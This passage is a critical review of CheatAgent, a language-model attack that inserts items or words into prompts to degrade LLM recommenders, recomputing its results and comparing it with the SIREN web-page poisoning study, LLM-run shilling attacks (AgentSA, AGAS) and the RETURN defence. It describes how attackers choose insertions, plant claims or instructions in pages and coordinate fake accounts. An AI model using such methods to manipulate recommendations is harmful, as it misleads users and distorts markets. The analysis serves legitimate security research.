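The remaining 40 queries would cover the clean prompt and 39 maskings. P5's template has about 15 words, counting the user's name and the question mark. Masking each of them would leave about 24 maskings for pairs of neighbouring items, which is the number of pairs in a history of 25 items. That length is plausible, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

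The settings for TALLRec can also be made to fit. The random starts take 216 queries and the updates and final choice take 180, which leaves 94 for masking a prompt with a longer instruction. The same results table gives another reason for caution. Ning and colleagues list 151 queries for BAE, a rival attack that tests 50 candidates per insertion. Three insertions and one clean query account for all 151, leaving none for finding which words matter, which BAE also has to do. If they also left masking out of CheatAgent's count, this reconstruction is wrong somewhere.

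On any breakdown of the queries that follows the published settings, the attacker uses more queries on the random starts than on any other stage, and about twice as many as on everything the agent does in response to feedback.

Finding the insertions for one input took 4.5 seconds. An attack on all 6,040 users in MovieLens-1M would take nearly three million queries and, at that speed, about seven and a half hours. Ning and colleagues suggest reducing the number of queries by sending the victim many altered prompts together. This would mean fewer requests, but the victim would still process 490 prompts per user, and a service that charges or sets limits by the prompt would count them all. The attacker also can't send everything at once, because each update depends on the results of the previous batch.

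### In what sense it is an agent

In the attack by Ning and colleagues, T5 only writes candidate insertions when instructed. A fixed program chooses the places, inserts the candidates, queries the victim and stops after a set number of rounds. T5 therefore has little opportunity to plan or reason, although Ning and colleagues call the attacker an autonomous agent and justify using a language model by its ability to plan and reason much as people do.

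*From Language to Action* (2025), a review of language-model agents, describes a common design with four parts: a profile that defines the agent's role, a memory, a planning component and a way of carrying out actions. Feedback connects them, so that the result of one action affects the next. CheatAgent has this feedback. Its instruction could count as a very short profile, and writing a candidate is loosely an action, but T5 does not plan or write out any reasoning.

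The attacking agent in CheatAgent has no tools either. The surrounding program makes every call to the victim recommender. By contrast, *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (2023), which Ning and colleagues cite, gives the example of HuggingGPT, which can call many other models to complete a task.

The prefix is the closest thing CheatAgent has to a memory, but it retains only the combined effect of a few small adjustments. The text that T5 receives never includes the failed candidates or the losses they caused. By contrast, Generative Agents, a system described in the 2023 survey, records events and retrieves the recent, relevant and important ones before each action.

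CheatAgent's update step uses a gradient calculation to change some numbers placed before a fixed instruction. Ning and colleagues call this step "self-reflection", which is misleading because it suggests that the model reads about its mistakes and works out what to do differently.

The word "agent" fits better in its older sense from reinforcement learning, meaning anything that acts, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Ning and colleagues also use reinforcement learning terms, calling the prefix's effect on T5 an "attack policy".

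The design also limits the attacker to language models it can run on its own hardware, because adjusting a prefix requires gradients. A stronger model available only as an online service could not simply replace T5. The attacker would have to tell that model in words how the victim responded. This might produce something much more like the agents in the two surveys, but it would be a different attack from the one Ning and colleagues tested.

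Any information the prefix captures about the victim is also soon lost, because the algorithm draws new random prefixes at each of the three places and for every user. The attack on the thousandth user therefore starts with no more information than the attack on the first.

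## How far a few insertions move the ranking

In tests by Ning and colleagues, CheatAgent made three insertions per prompt and reduced P5's hits by about 70% on MovieLens-1M (films) and LastFM (the artists people listened to on a music service), and by about 31% on Taobao (purchases on a Chinese shopping site). The table shows H@5, with the relative drop in brackets. The last column comes from the RETURN tests, in which Ning and colleagues edited only the user history.

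| Dataset and numbering | Clean | Three random items | CheatAgent | CheatAgent, history only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, sequential | 0.2116 | 0.2051 (3%) | 0.0614 (71%) | 0.0646 (69%) |
| LastFM, sequential | 0.0404 | 0.0394 (2%) | 0.0119 (70%) | 0.0138 (66%) |
| Taobao, sequential | 0.1420 | 0.1250 (12%) | 0.0985 (31%) | 0.0863 (39%) |
| MovieLens-1M, random | 0.1058 | 0.0859 (19%) | 0.0449 (58%) | 0.0421 (60%) |
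| LastFM, random | 0.0128 | 0.0156 (−21%) | 0.0101 (21%) | 0.0101 (21%) |
| Taobao, random | 0.1643 | 0.1345 (18%) | 0.1071 (35%) | 0.1012 (38%) |

On MovieLens-1M with sequential numbering, the attack cut H@10 by 63%, N@5 by 73% and N@10 by 68%.

The clean score of 0.2116 is higher than the 0.1916 that Xu and colleagues published for what seems to be the same model and wording. The 0.1916 is probably a misprint, because N@10 exceeds N@5 by 0.050 in their results, but the users whose film ranks sixth to tenth could add at most 0.033. Ning and colleagues' four scores are consistent with each other.

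### From scores to people

Multiplying H@5 by the number of users in a dataset gives the number of hits. Xu and colleagues list 1,090 users for LastFM. They took the data, already filtered, from *S^3-Rec* (2020), a paper on a conventional recommender, which lists the same number. Without an attack, P5's H@5 of 0.0404 means it put the right artist in its top five for 44 users (0.0404 × 1,090 = 44.04). Under attack, that number falls to 13 (12.97 before rounding).

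These counts are a reconstruction, because Ning and colleagues publish only ratios, but they fit very closely. The paper gives the relative drop as 0.7045, which is 1 − 13/44 to four decimal places. With random numbering, the drop is 0.2143, or 1 − 11/14. The same method works for the other two datasets. (The RETURN paper describes Taobao as having almost a million users, but the scores match the 6,104 who remain in Xu and colleagues' filtered version.)

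| Dataset, sequential numbering | Users | Clean hits | Hits under attack | Net loss, as a share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 1,278 | 371 | 15.0% |
| LastFM | 1,090 | 44 | 13 | 2.8% |
| Taobao | 6,104 | 867 | 601 | 4.4% |

The relative drop on LastFM is more than twice the drop on Taobao, but a larger share of users lost a hit to the attack on Taobao.

The LastFM results rest on very few people. If we treat each of the 44 hits as an independent trial, the margin of error on the 70% drop is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 on MovieLens-1M. With random numbering, LastFM has only 14 hits before any attack, and the results look like noise. CheatAgent left 11 hits, three random words left 10, and three random items raised the number to 17. CheatAgent's loss of three hits is too small to need an explanation, though Ning and colleagues may be right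 to attribute the weak result to P5's poor accuracy, which gives the attack little useful information to learn from.

The results on MovieLens-1M are the best evidence that the attack works. The number of users with the right film in their top five fell by a net 907. Under attack, only 313 users had the right film in sixth to tenth place, so for at least 594 users it fell from the top five to below tenth place, a drop of at least six places.

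Switching P5 from sequential to random numbering on MovieLens-1M would make its recommendations worse with or without an attack, even though sequential numbering suffered the larger relative drop. Under attack, P5 still had 371 hits with sequential numbering, compared with 271 with random numbering.

Xu and colleagues tested six conventional recommenders on MovieLens-1M, and the weakest had an H@5 of 0.0806. Three insertions lower P5's H@5 to 0.0614, which moves it from first place in that comparison to last, although nobody attacked the other six. P5's score is still about 40 times better than guessing.

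### Random insertions

Irrelevant items in a history normally reduce accuracy somewhat, so a fair baseline for an attack is inserting random items. On MovieLens-1M with sequential numbering, inserting three random items at random positions reduced P5's hits from 1,278 to 1,239. CheatAgent caused a drop about 23 times as large with the same number of insertions.

Ning and colleagues conclude from the random insertions that these recommenders are "highly vulnerable". A 3% drop is weak support for that. The evidence is stronger on Taobao, where random items reduce hits by 12%, and with random numbering, where they reduce hits by 18% or 19% on the two larger datasets. These figures are also the relevant ones for stray clicks.

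The type of insertion also matters, but which type does more damage varies by dataset. With sequential numbering, three random words did more damage than three random items on MovieLens-1M (8% versus 3%) but much less on Taobao (2% versus 12%). Taobao histories are short, so three false purchases make up a large part of P5's input.

Ning and colleagues also put random insertions at the places that CheatAgent had picked as important. On MovieLens-1M this raised the damage from 3% to 18%. They take this as evidence that choosing the place helps, and on that dataset it clearly does. On Taobao, however, H@5 fell by 11%, slightly less than with random items in random places, and the result with random numbering was similar.

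### Editing only the history

An attacker who cannot edit the prompt template can do about as much damage by editing user histories alone. In the RETURN tests, the attack on histories alone did slightly less damage than the original attack on two of the six combinations of dataset and numbering, the same on one and more on three. The largest difference was on Taobao with sequential numbering, where the drop was 31% with the original attack and 39% with the attack on histories alone.

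This is odd, because the original attacker could also have put all three insertions in the history. The likely reason is that masking a word poorly predicts the effect of inserting one beside it. On Taobao, where random words barely affected P5, an insertion in the template was probably wasted. Some of the difference may also be chance, since CheatAgent starts from random prefixes. Ning and colleagues fixed the random seeds in the RETURN tests and report no variation between runs.

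Xu and colleagues also trained P5 to make recommendations from the user's number alone, which allows a comparison between attacking the history and deleting it. With sequential numbering and a familiar wording, this version had an H@5 of 0.0310 on MovieLens-1M. P5 under attack still does about twice as well, so the genuine films in the history retain some value.

On LastFM the comparison is reversed. P5 found the right artist for 41 people when given only the user's number, but for only 13 or 15 when CheatAgent had added false items to the histories. An operator who knew that the histories were corrupt would do better to leave them out and ask a familiar question. The false items therefore mislead P5 as well as diluting the useful information in the prompt.

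### One insertion does most of the damage

In the RETURN tests, Ning and colleagues varied the maximum number of inserted items from one to five on LastFM, with sequential numbering. The table shows their scores converted to hits.

| Inserted items | Hits in top five | Relative drop | Hits in top ten | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | – | 66 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 55% | 43 | 35% |
| 2 | 15 | 66% | 28 | 58% |
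| 3 | 15 | 66% | 26 | 61% |
| 4 | 13 | 70% | 22 | 67% |
| 5 | 13 | 70% | 23 | 65% |

Five inserted items removed 31 hits from the top five, and the first item alone removed 24 of them. Three random items removed one hit in the original experiments and three in the RETURN tests, so a single well-chosen item does far more harm than several random ones.

The second inserted item has a larger effect than H@5 alone shows. After one insertion, 23 people had the right artist in sixth to tenth place, about as many as before the attack. After two, only 13 did. It looks as if the first item moved many of the right artists down the list and the second moved them out of the top ten.

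Beyond two inserted items, the differences are too small to interpret. Going from two insertions to five removed two more hits from the top five, and the fifth insertion restored one hit to the top ten. Diminishing returns are plausible, because the hits that survive the first insertions are likely to be the ones P5 predicted with the most confidence. Varying the number of insertions on MovieLens-1M, with its 1,278 hits, would test this much better.

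The curve shows results for CheatAgent, and a different attack might have a larger effect on the same histories. In the same LastFM tests, a simpler attack that also uses a language model left the recommender with only 7 hits.

### Results on TALLRec

Ning and colleagues could test TALLRec only on MovieLens-1M, because TALLRec needs ratings to separate liked items from disliked ones. They used 1,000 random users, since TALLRec's data preparation splits a long history into many segments that differ by only a film or two. They present the AUC results as a chart and conclude that CheatAgent works against TALLRec as well as P5.

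That conclusion depends heavily on the attacker knowing the right answer. AUC depends only on the order of the films, so it would not change if an attacker pushed every answer towards "No" by the same amount. CheatAgent pushes the model towards "No" when the user likes the film and towards "Yes" when the user dislikes it. This can in principle drive the AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. An outsider who had to guess the user's opinion of each film would sometimes push the model towards the correct answer, and those insertions would improve the AUC.

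### How small is a small change?

Ning and colleagues describe the insertions as slight, but how much they alter a history depends on its length, because the limit is three for every user. The next table shows how much of an average tampered history is false if all three insertions are items.

| Recommender and dataset | Genuine items in the history | Share of the tampered history that is false |
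|---|---|---|
| P5, MovieLens-1M | About 165 | 2% |
| P5, LastFM | About 47 | 6% |
| TALLRec, MovieLens-1M | 10 | 23% |
| P5, Taobao | About 7 | 31% |

The P5 rows use the average number of recorded choices per user, on the assumption that the prompt lists all of them, but it may well list fewer. CheatAgent's query count is consistent with a MovieLens prompt of about 25 films, which would make the false share 11%.

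The attack on Taobao can nearly double the length of a user's history. Xu and colleagues removed users with fewer than five purchases, so the shortest histories have four items after one is held out, and the attack inserts three more.

With sequential numbering, P5 had a smaller relative drop on Taobao than on the other two datasets, although one would expect the largest drop there. Part of the reason may be that its correct answers on Taobao ranked higher before the attack, so they had further to fall before counting as misses. On Taobao, 83% of the held-out items in the clean top ten were also in the top five, compared with 69% on MovieLens-1M. Ning and colleagues report averages over all users, so it is impossible to tell whether people with short histories were affected more than others in the same dataset.

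A change can also be small in the sense that it preserves the prompt's meaning, but how much a change alters the meaning has little to do with how much damage it does. Ning and colleagues reversed the question in the template by adding a single "not", so that it asked what is *not* the top recommended item. P5's H@5 on MovieLens-1M fell by only 6%, less than a tenth of the damage done by three item numbers that would mean nothing to a human reader. P5 had learned to answer every question about a history with a recommendation, and it mostly still did.

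It is more useful to ask whether insertions into a user's history should change the recommendation than how far they move it. Purchases are evidence of what someone wants, so if a person with seven purchases really did buy three more items, a good recommender should respond. A recommender that ignored them would be useless to anyone whose tastes had changed. In the classic attack on an image classifier, by contrast, altering a few pixels leaves a picture of a cat looking like a cat, so any new answer is a mistake.

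This makes the MovieLens-1M result more worrying than the one on Taobao. Three odd films among 165, or even among 25, are weak evidence of a person's taste and should not override the evidence from the others. On Taobao, some of the 31% drop may be a reasonable response to false evidence. A recommender that reacts quickly to genuine new choices will also react to invented ones unless it can tell them apart.

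### What the hit ratio leaves out

The hit ratio tracks only one item per user. On MovieLens-1M, that item was already outside the top five for 79% of users before the attack, so the attack could not lower their top-five hit ratio, however much it worsened their recommendations.

Gains also offset losses in these totals. The net loss of 39 hits after inserting random items could mean that 39 people lost a hit, or that 139 lost one and 100 gained one, which would make P5 far less stable. This is less of a concern for CheatAgent's results, because CheatAgent chooses insertions that lower the held-out item's rank and should seldom raise it by accident.

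To find out how much of the list changes, researchers would have to compare each user's list before and after the attack. Ning and colleagues measured overlap for the defence in the RETURN paper, but not for the attack. Their measure also pools all users' recommendations, so the overlap would be perfect even if users received each other's lists.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) treat accuracy as necessary but insufficient in *SRBench*, a set of tests for recommenders. They add several measures that would be useful here, including the average rating and average popularity of the recommended items. If an attack made P5 ignore a person's history and recommend well-known films that most people like, the hit ratio might fall sharply while the average rating stayed high. The user would then get a bland list rather than a bad one. If the average rating fell too, that would be better evidence for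 Ning and colleagues' claim that the attack makes the recommender favour items of no interest to the user.

CheatAgent's results also don't show whether an attacker could make a chosen item rise. A film drops out of the top five once any five of the other 3,400 or so rank above it, but to get a particular film into the top five, an attacker has to move it past nearly all the others. A 71% drop from pushing films out therefore doesn't predict success at promoting one. Zhao and colleagues, whose attack promotes chosen items, measure how often those items appear in users' recommendations. CheatAgent would need a similar test to show how useful it would be to a seller.

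### Newer models

Related work on models newer than P5 and TALLRec measures things other than the effect of tampering. Li and colleagues, for example, ran the same prompt repeatedly on 13 recommenders, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how much each one's lists overlapped. Future attack studies need to account for variation between runs, because a model that gives a different list each time will appear to react to an insertion even when the insertion has no effect. P5's beam search does not have this problem.

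*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an attacker who wants to know whether the system prompt contains a certain person's history as an example. The attacker replaces some items in that history with dissimilar ones, asks for ten films and looks at how the recommendations change. The attacker expects that a model with the original history in its prompt will tend to keep its original recommendations.

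Replacing more items did not always make this attack stronger. The flat end of CheatAgent's curve on LastFM looks similar, but that may be a coincidence, because this attack succeeds by correctly guessing whether the person's history was in the prompt. An attacker could do that well or badly regardless of how the quality of the recommendations changed.

A newer model could be either less or more sensitive to insertions. A model that reads titles and knows the films might recognise three horror films in a list of romantic comedies as out of place and give them little weight. It might also take them as a sign of a new interest, especially if they came last. Testing this would mean repeating the budget series on such a model, with random insertions for comparison and enough users to produce well over 44 hits before any insertions.

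## What the language model adds to simpler search

CheatAgent uses a language model to write its insertions, but it also chooses where to put them and tests many candidates on the victim recommender. An ordinary search program could do both. To measure what each part contributes, Ning and colleagues ran CheatAgent with parts removed and compared it with simpler attacks. The results below are relative drops in P5's H@5, with sequential numbering unless stated otherwise.

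### The place and the content

| Insertions | MovieLens-1M | LastFM | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items at random places | 3% | 2% | 12% |
| Random insertions at CheatAgent's places | 18% | 27% | 11% |
| The agent's insertions at random places | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| The agent's insertions at CheatAgent's places | 71% | 70% | 31% |

On MovieLens-1M, moving the agent's insertions to random places cuts the drop from 71% to 37%, while using random insertions at the agent's chosen places cuts it to 18%. Place and content also reinforce each other, because the agent's insertions cause a larger drop than random ones by 34 percentage points at random places and by 53 at the chosen places.

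On Taobao, the attack does better than three random items only when it combines good places with the agent's insertions. This is probably because a "random place" can be anywhere in the prompt, including the template. A Taobao prompt has about 15 words of template and about 7 items, so about two-thirds of random places are in the template, where extra words barely affect P5. The Taobao test may therefore mostly compare the history with the template, and provide little evidence about which places within the history are best.

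The comparison with random insertions favors the agent, because CheatAgent tests the agent's candidates on the victim before choosing one, while a random insertion goes into the prompt untested. The gap between 18% and 71% on MovieLens-1M therefore reflects the combined effect of the language model and the testing.

Ning and colleagues did not try a better control, which would draw random items, test each one on the victim and keep the most damaging. CheatAgent makes about 150 queries at each place, enough to test over 4% of the films in MovieLens-1M. On average, the most damaging of 150 random films would be among the most damaging 1% in the catalogue. Unless harmful films are very rare, this search should find one. It might well match T5, because P5's item numbers are meaningless to T5.

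### Learning from the victim

Ning and colleagues also tested the attack without its search for a starting prefix, without its updates to that prefix, and without either.

| Version | MovieLens-1M | LastFM | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, no prefix tuning | 60% | 66% | 28% |
| Updates from a random prefix | 62% | 64% | 28% |
| Best of ten prefixes, no updates | 66% | 68% | 31% |
| Full CheatAgent | 71% | 70% | 31% |

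Most of the damage occurs without any tuning. Ning and colleagues conclude that choosing a starting prefix and updating it are both necessary to strengthen the attack, but the evidence for the updates comes from one dataset, MovieLens-1M. When the results are converted to hits, the updates reduce P5's total from 439 to 371 on MovieLens-1M and from 14 to 13 on LastFM, and leave it at 601 on Taobao. The updates do even less when they start from a random prefix. Compared with no tuning, P5 then has 21 fewer hits on MovieLens-1M, one more on LastFM and four more on Taobao.

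A simpler design choice, how CheatAgent masks items to find the important positions, has an effect similar to that of the gradient updates. Masking single items instead of neighbouring pairs weakens the attack, leaving P5 with 50 more hits on MovieLens-1M and 37 more on Taobao. On Taobao, this difference is larger than the one made by all the gradient updates.

Ning and colleagues did not give the versions equal numbers of queries, so even the 68 hits on MovieLens-1M may come from the extra candidates the updates add rather than from learning.

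Feedback may still be important, since every version in the table uses the victim's responses to choose the places and presumably to choose among the candidates. The attempt to teach T5 from those responses adds little.

### Four simpler attacks

Ning and colleagues compared CheatAgent with four rivals, all limited to three insertions:

- The genetic attack starts with 50 candidates, breeds new ones from the most damaging over ten rounds, and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
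- BAE finds the important words, asks BERT (an older language model that fills gaps in text) for 50 words that would fit there, and keeps the most damaging.
- The reinforcement-learning attack uses a standard training method, PPO, to learn a policy for choosing insertions.
- LLMBA asks a language model for a few letters or words that would change the prediction, and adds them to the end of the prompt.

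| Attack | Queries | Seconds | MovieLens-1M | LastFM | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 550 | 1.22 | 61% | 39% | 9% |
| BAE | 151 | 2.72 | 24% | 59% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning | 501 | 5.37 | 9% | 27% | 3% |
| LLMBA | Not given | Not given | 11% | 0% | 5% |
| CheatAgent, untuned | Not given | Not given | 60% | 66% | 28% |
| CheatAgent | 490 | 4.50 | 71% | 70% | 31% |

With random numbering, the order changes in places:

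| Attack | MovieLens-1M | LastFM | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 24% | 43% | 5% |
| BAE | 11% | 64% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8% | 50% | 2% |
| LLMBA | 26% | −29% | 3% |
| CheatAgent, untuned | 51% | 43% | 30% |
| CheatAgent | 58% | 21% | 35% |

CheatAgent does the most damage in five of the six comparisons. The exception is LastFM with random numbering, where BAE does the most damage and the untuned agent does more than the tuned one, but P5 had only 14 hits there before the attack. On LastFM with sequential numbering, BAE leaves 18 of 44 hits. CheatAgent leaves 13, five fewer, but uses more than three times as many queries.

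The genetic search is the most useful comparison because it uses no language model and makes a similar number of queries. On MovieLens-1M with sequential numbering, it leaves P5 with 501 hits, compared with 510 for the untuned agent, so a search without a language model can evidently match an untuned T5. With random numbering, however, the genetic search causes a 24% drop, while the untuned agent causes a 51% drop.

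On Taobao, the genetic attack and the other three all do less damage than inserting three random items, whichever way the items are numbered. Attacks that test hundreds of candidates should do at least as well as random insertion. These four probably fall short because they mostly insert words, while CheatAgent mostly inserts items. BERT suggests words, and LLMBA's instruction asks for letters or words, but it is less clear what the genetic and reinforcement-learning attacks insert. If this explanation is right, CheatAgent's lead on Taobao is better evidence for the value of editing the history than for the value of a language model.

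The genetic attack and LLMBA also have to insert everything at the end of the prompt, while CheatAgent chooses where to insert. Comparing them with CheatAgent therefore changes both the position and the source of the insertions. This is a serious confound, since the choice of position alone accounts for about half of CheatAgent's effect on MovieLens-1M. Ning and colleagues could have removed it by running the genetic search at CheatAgent's positions, or by making CheatAgent insert at the end.

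The simpler search is also faster. The genetic attack makes 550 queries in 1.22 seconds, or about two milliseconds each. At that speed, CheatAgent's 490 queries would take 1.1 of its 4.5 seconds, and most of the rest would be for running and updating T5. An owner who tests a recommender on their own hardware cares more about time than queries, and the genetic attack could make about 2,000 queries in 4.5 seconds. Ning and colleagues did not test how much damage it would do with that many.

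### The same method, harmless and devastating

LLMBA had no effect on P5's H@5 on LastFM, where P5 had 44 hits both before and after the attack. But when Ning and colleagues tested their RETURN defence on the same dataset, an attack called PA, which also gets its insertions from a language model, left P5 with only 7 hits, a drop of 84%. CheatAgent, restricted to editing the user history, left 15, a drop of 66%.

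Both attacks are versions of a method proposed in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, by Xilie Xu and colleagues, which both papers cite. The method uses a prompt to make a language model write misleading inputs. One version had no effect in the first set of tests, and the other beat CheatAgent in the second.

LastFM is a small sample, but the drop from 44 hits to 7 is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The eight-person gap between PA and CheatAgent could more easily be due to chance, though PA also leaves fewer hits in the top ten, 16 compared with 26 for CheatAgent.

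The most likely cause is again the kind of edit. LLMBA added words to the end of the prompt, whereas the RETURN tests put the insertions in the user's history. LLMBA gives its language model almost the same instruction that CheatAgent uses for template edits, apart from the position. But the untuned agent, which can also insert items, causes a 66% drop on LastFM, where LLMBA causes none.

Other differences might matter too. Ning and colleagues say that PA uses a language model to generate the insertions, but not which model it uses, how many items it adds, where it puts them or whether it tests them on the victim first. If PA added more than three items, its win over CheatAgent would be weak evidence that its method is better. If it added three without testing any, then on LastFM a single request to a language model did better than CheatAgent's masking, prefix search and updates combined,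 which would be a damaging result for CheatAgent. Somebody should repeat the test on MovieLens-1M, where the numbers are large enough to show which attack is better.

### Attackers that read the response

CheatAgent is a weak test of what a language model can learn from feedback because T5 never receives the victim's responses as input. Later attackers use models that can take the response as input and choose what to change.

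*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, that recommend restaurants, hotels and tours from a fixed set of saved web pages. The attacker, also Sonnet 5, edits one page to move a chosen business to first place. Because the recommenders use no user history, the results are evidence about the attacker's method, not about how easily false items in a history mislead a recommender.

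After each attempt, a judge model reads the recommendations, finds the business's rank and scores the result from 1 to 10. The attacker then receives the full answer and the changes in rank and score. It has up to 20 attempts and a memory of its last eight turns. In each trial, it can use only one of 23 editing techniques, such as planting a claim in the visible text or hiding a claim in an image description.

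The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, and in none of 160 runs with unedited pages. Twelve trials succeeded on the first attempt, 40 within five and 51 within ten. SIREN used about 13 calls to the recommender per trial and CheatAgent used 490 queries per input, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Each SIREN call also used many tokens, because the recommender had to read a whole set of web pages. The experiment's eight runs used 444 million tokens.

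More attempts brought more successes, as they would even if the attacker learned nothing from earlier ones. If each attempt independently had the same 12-in-124 chance of success as the first, about 87% of trials would succeed within 20 attempts. Only 50% did, probably because some techniques hardly ever work.

A success rate that rises over successive attempts would suggest learning, because without learning the rate would fall as the easy trials succeed early and leave the hard ones. In the 46 trials that tested all the techniques on Sonnet 5, two succeeded in the first five attempts, six in the next five and four in the last ten. This pattern is consistent with learning, but the numbers are too small to show much.

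One trial shows how the attacker can use feedback and how easily its skill can be overestimated. The attacker was promoting a wildlife tour operator that the recommender had left out of its top three. When the attacker used vague praise, the operator received only an honourable mention. On the seventh attempt, the attacker invented statistics similar to the review counts and ratings that the recommender had cited for the operator's rivals, and the operator rose to second place. On the eighth, it repeated the claim across many links, and the operator disappeared from the list. On the ninth, it went back to the edits from the seventh, and this time the operator came first.

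Imitating the rivals' statistics was a sensible response to the text of the answer, and CheatAgent's labels of plus or minus one could not have prompted it. But the last step looks like luck, since what appear to be the same edits had earned second place two attempts earlier. Sonnet 5's answers vary from run to run, so an attacker that stops at its first success will sometimes stop at edits that won by chance. When Caville and colleagues replayed the winning edits in new sessions, the business came first 94% of the time with Haiku 4.5 and 58% of the time with Sonnet 5.

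As with CheatAgent, success depended heavily on the kind of edit. Planting lists and ranking claims in a page's visible text succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while planting instructions to the recommender there succeeded in 2 of 12. The attacker had the same feedback and number of attempts in both cases. Caville and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the effect of feedback from that of repeated attempts. They say this would require a matched comparison with an attacker that gets no feedback.

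Other attackers use language models to run fake accounts, which is called shilling. *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentSA, in which GPT-4o-mini invents people who would plausibly like the promoted product. The same model then plays each person, choosing, rating and reviewing other products as well as the promoted one. The attack targets conventional recommenders that learn from the fake ratings and, in some cases, the fake reviews.

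AgentSA gets almost no feedback. Each fake user sees batches of products and remembers its own ratings and reviews, but never learns whether the promoted product is rising. Gu and colleagues simulated even the batches, choosing them by popularity. They also removed six parts of the attack in turn, but none of these tests measures the effect of feedback about the attack's success, because the attack doesn't use any.

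Those tests still give evidence of what a language model can add when the recommender under attack uses text. On Amazon books, with one of the recommenders that uses reviews, AgentSA put the promoted book in the top ten for 1.12% of users. That share fell to 0.72% without the written reviews, and to 0.78% when random personas replaced the ones inferred from the book. A random search over item numbers can neither write reviews nor infer personas. The advantage was less reliable when the recommender used only ratings. One simple attack, which gives popular products the top rating and random ones the lowest, almost equalled AgentSA on books (18.9% for both, after rounding) and beat it on pet supplies (11.6% against 9.3%).

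The agentic group attack, or AGAS, described in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), makes far more use of feedback. One language model, the Coordinator, directs a group of fake accounts that rate items over several rounds. After each round, the Coordinator receives the promoted item's average rank in the lists shown to the fake accounts, the change in that rank, and the share of ratings that the platform accepted. It then picks a strategy and tells each account to explore, rate ordinary items as cover, push the promoted item or do nothing.

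In the early rounds, the Coordinator uses this feedback to guess the type of recommender. If directly rating the promoted item improves its rank, the recommender probably matches users and items by their vectors, and the accounts keep rating the item. If not, the Coordinator assumes the recommender works on a network of users and items, and tells the accounts to rate items that link the promoted one to real users.

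Nguyen and colleagues also tested AgentSA, which, unlike AGAS, does not track the item's rank. On MovieLens-100K, a smaller set of film ratings, with a standard vector-based recommender, AGAS got an unpopular film into the top ten for 4.0% of test users and AgentSA for 1.3%. The comparison is rough because AGAS also coordinates its accounts and changes their roles, so feedback may explain only part of the gap. Their ablation, which removes one strategy at a time, does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the Coordinator still receives the rank and can respond in other ways. A direct test would keep the Coordinator, the accounts and all the strategies, but give the Coordinator ranks from an unrelated campaign.

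## Whether the insertions can be noticed and removed

Ning and colleagues describe CheatAgent's insertions as "imperceptible". To support this, they ran the original and altered prompts through bge-large-en, the same embedding model that CheatAgent uses in its final choice, and compared the vectors. The vectors stayed very similar under every attack. Inserting random items changed them least and CheatAgent changed them second least, so Ning and colleagues conclude that CheatAgent is harder to detect than most of its rivals.

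This test is poor at detecting an odd item in a list of item numbers. An embedding model trained on ordinary text has no information about which films the same people watch, so it treats item_1009 and item_2077 as two similar strings. If an attacker adds three numbers to a list of 25, the vector hardly changes, whether the person would love or hate the films. The test is better at detecting changes to the template's wording, which is probably why random items appeared less suspicious than random words.

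Testing whether practical checks find the insertions would be more useful than the similarity test. Users who look through their own history might notice a film they never watched. An operator could check whether each item number exists or whether each item fits with the others, neither of which the similarity test does. CheatAgent's insertions may even be easy to catch by checking fit, because its instruction for history edits is to choose items the user would not be interested in.

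### How RETURN looks for odd items

RETURN, the defence that Ning and colleagues published in 2025, checks whether the items in a user's history fit together. It counts how often pairs of items occur together in other people's histories and uses the counts to clean the user's history before it reaches the recommender. The recommender needs no retraining. In the experiments, the counts came from the recommender's training data.

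RETURN keeps separate counts for each distance. People often buy a phone and a phone case one after the other, so that pair has a high count at distance 1. The score of item i adds up its links to every other item j in the history:

Aᵢ = sum over j of (times i and j occur together at their distance) / (times i occurs with any item at that distance)

Ning and colleagues call this an occurrence probability, but it is a sum of shares and can exceed 1. RETURN uses it to rank the items, find any that score zero, and weight the other items when choosing a replacement.

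The shopper with the stray tie has the history skirt, tie, heels. The counts below are invented, with 100 recorded pairings for each item at each distance.

| Pair | Distance | Pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Skirt and tie | 1 | 1 |
| Tie and heels | 1 | 0 |
| Skirt and heels | 2 | 20 |

The skirt scores 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21, the heels score 0.20 and the tie scores 0.01. RETURN would delete the tie if it scored zero, but one person bought a tie next to a skirt, so RETURN instead replaces it with the item that fits best between the skirt and the heels, giving more weight to whichever of the two has the higher score. A blouse with 15 pairings next to skirts and 10 next to heels scores 0.15 × 0.21 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.052. A handbag with 5 pairings next to skirts and 18 next to heels scores 0.047, so RETURN picks the blouse and the history becomes skirt, blouse, heels.

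RETURN has therefore added a purchase the user never made. Ning and colleagues prefer this to deleting every suspicious item, because deletion could leave the recommender with too little information.

The number of false items is unknown, so RETURN draws a random number, usually three or four, and cleans that many of the lowest-scoring items. It does this ten times, the recommender runs on all ten versions, and a vote decides the final list. On LastFM this took 0.86 seconds per recommendation, compared with 0.30 seconds for deleting three random items.

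### How much RETURN recovers

The table shows P5's H@5. CheatAgent could edit only the user history, with three insertions.

| Dataset and numbering | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with RETURN | Clean, with RETURN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, sequential | 0.2116 | 0.0646 | 0.1384 | 0.1675 |
| LastFM, sequential | 0.0404 | 0.0138 | 0.0266 | 0.0376 |
| Taobao, sequential | 0.1420 | 0.0863 | 0.1124 | 0.1006 (doubtful) |
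| MovieLens-1M, random | 0.1058 | 0.0421 | 0.0929 | 0.0944 |
| LastFM, random | 0.0128 | 0.0101 | 0.0138 | 0.0156 |
| Taobao, random | 0.1643 | 0.1012 | 0.1317 | 0.1239 |

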